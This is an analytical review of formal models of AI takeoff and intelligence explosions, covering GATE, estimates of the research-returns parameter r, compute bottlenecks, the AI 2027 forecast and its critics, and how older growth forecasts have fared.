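People who compare economic forecasts have mostly used GATE as an extreme. A table in *forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) lists it at 30% a year, next to estimates of less than one percentage point from the OECD and the European Central Bank. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) includes Epoch AI in a range of forecasts from 0.1% to 30% extra growth a year, a difference of close to a quadrillion dollars by 2035. These comparisons are somewhat misleading, because Epoch AI doesn't present GATE's output as a forecast.

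*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes GATE as combining AI forecasts with a model of how new technology spreads through the economy (economic diffusion) and estimates of when organisations will deploy it. That is too generous, since Potlogea and Ho say they don't explicitly model diffusion. Epoch AI's *epoch impact report 2025* calls GATE the most complete macroeconomic model of AI automation Epoch knows of, but lists matching the model to real data as future work.

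### From speed to investment

GATE moved the question from how long takeoff would last to how much society should invest in AI. Fradkin thought the model was most useful for helping economists and technologists discuss such questions, because they could see each other's assumptions.

The planner's $25 trillion investment is the best choice only if AI does nothing except raise consumption, because GATE has no variable for the harm AI might cause. Golub pointed out that AI developers don't pay for all of that harm, which could include political instability or losing control of weapons, so society might be better off if they invested less.

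## Models of AI research that accelerates itself, 2024–2026

Between 2024 and 2026, a second group of modellers asked whether AI that does AI research could keep improving faster and faster on a fixed stock of hardware. GATE doesn't include this feedback loop. The modellers left out chip production and most of the economy because chip factories take years to build, while a company can run a better algorithm on the chips it already has.

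In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that software progress alone might be enough to cause an intelligence explosion, which they called a "software intelligence explosion". They were replying to sceptics, who had often pointed out that AI couldn't speed up hardware production very much. They also thought a software intelligence explosion would weaken AI regulation, since most proposals rely on tracking hardware.

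A model that covers only software progress needs far fewer inputs than GATE or Davidson's 2023 model. In the simplest version, whether progress speeds up depends on two exponents.

### Deriving the threshold

In the idea production function, dA/dt = L^λ·A^φ, let A be the efficiency of AI software and L the amount of research labour. On a fixed set of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. If AI does all the research, L is therefore proportional to A, and with suitable units the growth rate is A^(λ+φ−1). As in Good's loop, growth accelerates if λ + φ is above 1. When φ is below 1, we can rearrange this condition as

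r = λ/(1 − φ) > 1

This is the same r as in Davidson's 2023 model. If λ is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but twice as many researchers are available to do it.

| With λ = 1 | r = 0.7 | r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| φ | −0.43 | 0.29 |
| Research needed for each doubling, relative to the last | 2.69 | 1.64 |
| Number of researchers, relative to the last doubling | 2 | 2 |
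| Time needed, relative to the last doubling | 1.35 | 0.82 |
| Time for ten doublings, if the first takes a month | 53 months | 4.8 months |

With r = 0.7, software never stops improving, but the tenth doubling alone takes over 14 months. With r = 1.4, infinitely many doublings take a total of about 5.6 months, at which point the level of software in the equation becomes infinite.

Two loops with the same r can run at different speeds. If r is 1.4 but λ is only 0.5, because researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts, each doubling takes 91% as long as the last, and the model reaches infinity after nearly 11 months. In a July 2026 Epoch AI report cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), Phil Trammell argues that such limits on parallel work could delay a singularity even after AI has automated research.

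Like the k in Yudkowsky's 2013 agenda, r has a threshold at one, but the two parameters imply different growth on either side of it. Software never levels off when r is below one, and it grows hyperbolically rather than exponentially when r is constant and above one.

### Estimates of r

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input, as Davidson did in 2023. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) showed in *Estimating Idea Production* that this estimate can be far off. The efficiency of the chess program Stockfish grew by 55% a year, while the number of tests its developers ran grew by 23%, which gives an r of 2.4. When they fitted a model to the whole time series, allowing for sudden jumps in progress, they estimated r at only 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The simple ratio is reliable only when both growth rates have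 become steady.

They had much less data for four other kinds of software.

| Software | Estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Boolean satisfiability | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

Only one interval lies entirely above 1. Each estimate uses a single figure for progress over a period of 4 to 21 years and measures research by counting the people who wrote relevant papers. Erdil and colleagues warned that such counts can be too narrow or too broad, and can leave out other causes of progress, such as more computing power for experiments.

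They found a similar problem in the American data behind Bloom's estimate. Research effort and productivity had grown so closely together that the data couldn't rule out λ = 0, which would mean that adding researchers has no effect. The conclusion that ideas get harder to find could still be right, but it depends heavily on prior beliefs about what drives productivity.

Eth and Davidson used similar evidence but also tried to count improvements that efficiency figures miss, such as making a chatbot better at holding a useful conversation. With these included, their best guess for r was about 1 to 4. Because researchers had made this progress while their computing power was growing quickly, Eth and Davidson lowered the guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips. That range falls on both sides of the threshold, so the conclusion depends on the adjustment for chips as well as the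 original data.

### Does scarce computing power block the loop?

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If experiments limit progress, a million extra automated researchers will mostly wait to use the chips.

Eth and Davidson thought there were ways around this. More efficient algorithms reduce the computation each experiment needs, and researchers can often use small systems to predict how a large one will behave. OpenAI, for instance, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. Automated researchers could also find bugs before running an experiment, and stop it as soon as the result was clear.

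Another objection is that training a new system can take months. Eth and Davidson replied that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If efficiency improves 30-fold, they could train in a third of the time and use the remaining factor of ten to improve the system. They concluded that retraining would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how the threshold changes when research needs both labour and computing power. The change depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two. γ is the weight of computing power in research. The last column uses the earlier example with r = 1.4.

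| Elasticity | Condition for an explosion | With λ = 1 and φ = 0.29 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ + φ > 1 | Explodes |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − γ)λ + φ > 1 | Explodes if γ is below 0.29 |
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | Doesn't explode |

The last condition is very demanding. If φ were above 1, a constant number of human researchers would already be enough for an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If companies responded by using a lot more of it per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes. This method gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would make a software explosion possible.

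They then changed one assumption and supposed that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the best current models, so that progress depends on how many such experiments a company can afford. Each of these experiments became more expensive, because models grew faster than computing prices fell. The estimated elasticity was now −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

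The two versions also differ on Eth and Davidson's first workaround. In the second version, better algorithms don't let a company run more experiments, because they increase the effective size of the best models by the same proportion. The central question is therefore probably whether researchers can learn what they need from experiments far below the frontier.

The data aren't enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. The exact fraction doesn't affect the estimates, but a change in it over time could. They also noted that if the first version was correct, adding the size of the best models shouldn't have changed its estimate of 2.58. The change is a reason to doubt that estimate, but it isn't strong evidence for the second one, −0.10.

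An elasticity below 1 could still allow a large temporary speed-up, as with bottlenecks in the wider economy. If labour and computing power start with equal weight and the elasticity is 0.8, unlimited researchers could raise the pace of research 16-fold.

### Three models of the speed-up

The threshold only determines whether progress accelerates. To estimate how far and how fast it would go, modellers need more inputs.

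In August 2025, Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* added three parameters to r: how much software progress speeds up when AI first takes over all the research, how far software is from its physical limits, and how much researchers get in each other's way. The distance to the limits affects how long r can stay above 1. Davidson and Houlden estimated a chance of about 60% that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. Unlike the 2023 model, theirs leaves out partial automation, so it starts only when AI can do all the research.

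The takeoff forecast for AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, sets out four milestones, from an AI that can do all the coding in AI research to general superintelligence. For each gap between milestones, the forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need to cross it without AI's help, then divided by how much AI would speed up the work. They guessed that this multiplier would be 5 at the first milestone and 25 at the second, and would reach the thousands by the last. Their median time from the first milestone to the last was about a year. The forecast doesn't use r directly, and it accounts for diminishing returns only in the guesses about how long humans would take, so its assumptions about those returns are hard to check. The blogger titotal later criticised the companion forecast of when the first milestone would arrive.

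The same group released the AI Futures Model in December 2025. It separately represents coding, computing power for experiments, and "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. In the model, AI can therefore automate coding completely while poor taste or limited computing power still holds research back. The AI Futures Model put full automation of coding about three years later than the group's previous model did, mainly because partial automation sped up research less in the new model.

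*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also models partial automation. In this model, better technology lets each chip do more research and shrinks the share of research tasks that only people can do. The second effect matters a great deal because research tasks are hard to substitute for one another. The model leaves out the need for chips to run experiments, so it can't help resolve the dispute over Whitfill and Wu's two estimates.

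### A first test of whether the loop sustains itself

By 2026, AI was doing enough research work for economists to ask whether the loop was already strong enough. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, defined a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any growth in staff or computing power. It requires

r × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from software efficiency) > 1

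The last two terms are elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity for each 1% change in another. Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

The estimate of r is about 1, because software efficiency had grown about as fast as research staff and computing power, roughly tripling each year. Tripling software efficiency adds about seven points to the index. The loop is therefore strong enough if each point raises research effort by about 15%, which roughly triples it over seven points.

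The best available evidence on this gain was a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them four times as productive. The index rose by 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, AI's benefit to engineers was unclear. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded. Productivity would have had to rise about tenfold to reach the threshold.

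Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the loop wasn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, but that it was probably getting stronger. They called the calculation very rough, and plausible changes to it can reverse the answer:

- Their r uses an estimate that software efficiency triples each year. They also cite one in which it grows tenfold. This would raise r to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7% a point.
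- The 9% is an average over a period in which the gain was probably rising. If it rose steadily from zero, it would now be about 17%.
- The fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, because people reported it themselves. It also measures how much faster people do their own work, and research needs chips as well as people. A twofold gain would make the average only 4%.

The calculation is more useful for identifying which numbers matter than for ruling out an acceleration that has already begun. Forecasters also disagreed. In August 2025, the median expert in a METR study gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Clark was forecasting a different event, which could happen without a self-sustaining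 acceleration if r was low.

There is also some direct evidence that AI's contribution levels off quickly. METR tested agents on speeding up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while human researchers kept finding more. If AI improves only some parts of the training process, the other parts limit the total gain. For example, if two necessary steps use equal amounts of computation and AI removes almost all the computation from one of them, total efficiency only doubles.

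Past software progress may also have depended on growing computing power in a way that r doesn't capture. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many new algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In an extreme case, better algorithms would be useless until developers had enough chips. But researchers may have found such algorithms because they expected to have more chips every year. If the supply stopped growing, they might look for algorithms that improve small training runs instead.

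AI could also become much better at optimising algorithms, where it can easily check its results, without becoming much better at most other work. AI research would then speed itself up while the economy barely changed. A model with a single measure of capability can't represent this possibility.

AI companies could resolve some of this uncertainty. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI for their own research. They suggested that companies publish these figures and, ideally, randomly vary how much labour and computing power each team gets. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

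## Methodological objections to formal takeoff models

Some critics think that modellers choose the answer when they choose an equation, that they guess too many of the inputs, or that they rarely check their forecasts. These objections apply to most models since Hanson's. Better data from AI companies would narrow the estimates of r, but it wouldn't satisfy these critics.

### The shape of the curve can decide the forecast

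In the growth equation, even a small positive B leads to infinity, and past data rarely show which kind of curve is right until the curves are very far apart.

AI 2027 forecasts when AI will do all the coding in AI research by extrapolating the "time horizon" that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures for each new model. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the AI completes 80% of the time. The forecast starts at 15 minutes, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. In one version, later doublings take just as long. In another, which the forecasters called superexponential, each takes 10% less time than the one before.

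After a year, the two versions give horizons of 95 and 115 minutes, a difference that METR's error bars would hide. After three years they give 64 hours and about 9,900 hours, or five years of full-time work. (These figures leave out any help that AI gives to researchers.)

The second version reaches infinity after 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, whatever the starting horizon. When one reader lowered that horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date for the automated coder was still mid-2026, although the median was 2035.

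titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. Each had three adjustable numbers, and they fitted almost equally well. One gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other gave a few months.

Steady growth isn't a neutral choice either, since Sandberg noticed that economists usually seemed to pick equations that rule out explosive growth.

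Modellers can reply that they choose a curve for the mechanism behind it as well as its fit to the data. The AI 2027 forecasters argued that long tasks require few skills beyond those needed for somewhat shorter ones, so going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks should be easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. They admitted that their curve was fairly arbitrary, but found titotal's alternative less plausible. Their argument is a reason to expect some acceleration, but not a reason to expect each doubling of task length to take 10% less time than the last, rather than 2% or 20% less.

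A better response is to run the model with several curves and publish all the results. The forecasters partly did this, giving the exponential and superexponential versions about 40% each. In the review of GATE that Epoch AI published, Golub similarly asked how much the conclusions would change if steady trends in software efficiency were really the early parts of S-curves.

### Guesses that look like measurements

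In 2013, Yudkowsky asked for a formal model, but he expected it to answer only a few yes-or-no questions. Cotra's biological anchors model estimated a date for transformative AI. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky argued that nobody could calculate such a date this way.

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the arrival date of advanced AI depended on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. People can extrapolate available computing power from a graph, but they know almost nothing about how much they need. He illustrated the problem with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if this were exactly true, nobody could work out when the world would end without knowing today's minimum.

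Cotra's forecast gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, an Astral Codex Ten article about the dispute. Yudkowsky thought that averaging several irrelevant estimates would still produce an irrelevant one. He also suspected that "tunable underdetermined parameters" had helped put the median about 30 years away, the interval that AI forecasts always give according to a half-serious law attributed to Charles Platt.

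Yudkowsky's most useful challenge to Cotra's model was to test it against the past. Cotra assumed that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a task every two to three years. If that rate had held since 2006, researchers then should have been able to match any AI system of 2021 with about 50 times the computing power it used. Yudkowsky thought this was obviously false, because researchers in 2006 didn't yet know how to train deep networks well.

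Davidson's colleague Holden Karnofsky defended Cotra in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific weaknesses that critics had pointed out, but still found the method useful. In his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he argued that by the time somebody can afford to train a brain-sized network by brute force, somebody will probably have found either that route to AI or a cheaper one. The estimate would then be a rough upper limit on how long AI will take, and a new approach would only bring the date forward.

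This works only if brute force would eventually succeed. Yudkowsky expected systems like GPT-3 to stop improving soon after GPT-3's level. Karnofsky thought a design close to GPT-3's would probably succeed with decades of further work.

Karnofsky also replied that no one had to accept the forecast's 30 years. His own median was 40 years away, and people he knew had used the same analysis to get 15 or less. This answers the suspicion about Platt's law well, but it supports Yudkowsky's broader complaint, because the disagreement came from people's judgements about the inputs.

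Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, examined which inputs to Cotra's model were wrong. Cotra had assumed that algorithms would improve more slowly than they had in image recognition, where the computation needed halved every 16 months. Later estimates are that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, which halves the computation needed about every eight months. Her adjustment therefore made the estimate worse, and much of the error carried over into Davidson's model.

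Alexander found no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky had expected. Yudkowsky had correctly expected Cotra's estimated date to be too late. He was also right that one poorly known input could make the date badly wrong, but researchers could measure the input that mattered most.

### When the graph doesn't come from the model

Readers can't dispute a modeler's guess if they don't know about it. After reading the roughly 300 lines of code behind the AI 2027 timelines forecast, titotal found several places where the write-up gave the wrong impression.

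The forecasters' preferred method included fitting a curve to scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, to estimate when AI would match the best human score. The code never used this fit and instead used dates the forecasters entered by hand. One forecaster gave a range of August 2025 to November 2026, while the fit gave early 2026 to early 2027. titotal first called this a falsehood but withdrew the word after finding the hand-entered dates in a table in the write-up.

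A widely shared graph of AI's time horizon also didn't come from the model. Its caption said each doubling was 15% easier than the last, but the code used 10%. The graph left out the two oldest systems, and including them would have made the fit look worse. Members of the team had plotted new AI systems on this graph and presented the match as weak evidence for their forecast.

Running the code backwards, titotal found another problem. The model implied that AI's help had made AI research 66% faster than in 2022, while one of the forecasters had estimated a speedup of 3% to 30%.

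The forecasters paid titotal a $500 bounty. They agreed that the graph didn't represent a typical run of the model and that they should have explained the hand-entered dates more clearly. They also dropped one argument for acceleration, which was that companies now release systems sooner after training them. As titotal had pointed out, this makes recent progress look faster than it was.

They defended adjusting the results by judgement, however. A curve fitted to the RE-Bench scores without a guessed ceiling would level off at about 0.5, although people had already written solutions that scored 1. They argued that ignoring those solutions would have been worse than guessing a ceiling. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* takes a similar view. It welcomes the criticism but argues that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. The defence seems right about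 the ceiling, but it doesn't excuse the graph, because readers couldn't have known that it wasn't the model's output.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives later dates than the team's previous model, and attributes the change more to better modelling than to new evidence. The choice of equations therefore affected the dates more than eight months of new data did. Users can now replace the superexponential curve with an exponential or slower one, though the team still prefers the superexponential.

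Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, had allowed for unknown mistakes of this kind. The old model gave him a median of December 2028, but he set his own at 2030, which he later thought looked more accurate. He adjusted the new model's result for the same reason, moving his median from late 2030 to mid-2032.

### Thorstad's objection to the growth assumptions

A well-coded model can still rest on an implausible assumption. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad examined the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. The claim requires growth in intelligence to keep accelerating for a long time. Thorstad argued that such a strong claim needs very strong evidence, and that Chalmers and Bostrom hadn't provided it.

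His reasons for doubt include bottlenecks, physical limits and the growing difficulty of finding ideas. He also points out that exponential increases in computing power have often brought only linear improvements in performance, as in chess.

Thorstad is right about the philosophical arguments, since Chalmers's comparison with Turing is weak evidence and nobody has measured Bostrom's recalcitrance.

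The later models are less vulnerable to this objection because they already include diminishing returns. Moore's law shows that diminishing returns alone don't settle whether a takeoff would occur. Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of chips every two years took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. But density grew by about 35% a year over that period and research effort by only 7%, so r, the number of times density doubled for each doubling of effort, was about five. That is far above 1, even though ideas had become much harder to find.

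The models also allow for linear gains, as in GATE's curve relating compute to automated tasks. Whether a gain is linear depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten.

These replies show that an explosion is compatible with diminishing returns, but not that one will happen. Estimates of r for AI software fall on both sides of 1, and nobody has settled whether scarce computing power would stop the feedback loop. However, most modellers claim less than the hypothesis Thorstad criticised. If r stayed above 1 for only a few doublings, AI could still make several years of progress in one year and then slow down.

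### Forecasts that have come due

No takeoff has happened yet, so nobody can test a takeoff model on one. Modellers usually test their equations on the same history that they used to choose them. Yudkowsky expected that somebody in 2040 would claim in hindsight that everything had followed a trend, but that nobody could say beforehand which trend.

A few models include dates that people can now check. As of early October 2026, von Foerster's date of 13 November is five weeks away. His curve puts today's population at about two trillion, but the actual figure is about 8.3 billion.

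The curve began to fail decades ago, but this was hard to see in the population total. Scaled to match the 1960 population, the curve gives 5.5 billion people for 1990, when there were 5.3 billion. By then it implied growth of 2.7% a year, while actual growth was below 2% and falling. For 2000 it gives 7.6 billion, but the actual population was just over 6 billion. A forecast of a total can therefore look accurate for a generation after actual growth has departed from the forecast rate.

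The failed prediction shows that people stopped turning better technology into faster population growth. It doesn't refute Kremer's explanation of why growth sped up before 1960, or models of output. But using the same equation is risky, because the feedback behind it can weaken long before the date when the equation reaches infinity.

Hanson's median date for the next growth mode, around 2025, has also passed, and the world economy is still growing at roughly 3% a year. This is weak evidence against his forecast, since a well-calibrated forecaster's median dates should be too early about half the time. It is even weaker evidence against his model of machine workers, because the date came from his separate analysis of history.

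A less famous prediction from that analysis is a better test. In Hanson's fitted curve, industry doubles every 6.3 years and overtakes farming as the largest part of output in 2020. At that point, the economy should be growing at about the average of the two modes' rates, or 5.5% a year, and accelerating towards 11%. In Roodman's data, growth averaged 3.5% from 2010 to 2019. This counts against the curve and against the doubling time of weeks that Hanson projected from it.

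The compute-based models have erred in the other direction, by underestimating growth. John Crox reran Davidson's 2023 model with later data in *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025). Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 2.5-fold a year, but Epoch AI's estimates implied about 12-fold. With these figures, the model's forecast for full automation moved from 2040 to late 2034.

Crox then assumed that AI systems in 2024 could do 2.5% of AI research tasks, which lowered the training requirement for AGI from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. Together, the two changes moved the date to late 2028. After allowing for slower growth in spending and considering several scenarios, Crox settled on an average of about 2030.

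The first change corrects a forecast that was clearly wrong. The second is another judgement and accounts for about half the total shift. Alexander noted that 2030 matches current opinion, but this doesn't confirm the model, since current opinion could also be wrong.

The same problem affects claims that such models have a good record. In 1988 Moravec used the brain's computing power to predict human-level AI between 2010 and 2020. Karnofsky called this impressive compared with the common view that AI was nowhere close. But he was judging it against another forecast, his own median of about 2060.

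### What people did with the models

Sandberg argued that modelling can be useful even if the dates it predicts are inaccurate, because writing equations forces people to show their assumptions. He also argued that seeing how the results change with those assumptions may be more valuable than the predictions.

Cotra's forecast supports the first part of this. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input, so readers knew which input most needed checking. Once researchers had better measurements, Crox could put them into Davidson's model without building a new one. But Cotra's checks on how much each input mattered were not an adequate warning, because they gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect. One reason, which the researcher Marius Hobbhahn had identified, is that she used single values for important inputs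 instead of ranges.

Hundreds of people commented on the AI 2027 scenario before publication, though some saw only parts of it, and the problems in the timelines code became widely known only after titotal examined it. Another reader, in *The practical value of flawed models*, describes setting the probability of the superexponential curve to about zero because it looked suspicious, but missing many of the other problems. Publishing the code let critics make specific objections, but very few of the almost a million people who visited the website would have read the code.

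The later model changed its developers' minds, which is some evidence against the charge that forecasters only adjust inputs until they get the answer they want. In December 2025, Kokotajlo still felt that full coding automation was less than five years away, but he moved his forecast to a later date, mostly because he trusted the model more than his intuition.

Specific criticism has helped less where nobody could collect better data. Roodman's 2026 posting still used the ancient population figures that Garfinkel had questioned. Benzell and Fradkin objected to GATE's compute curve, but Epoch AI has put off matching the model to real data.
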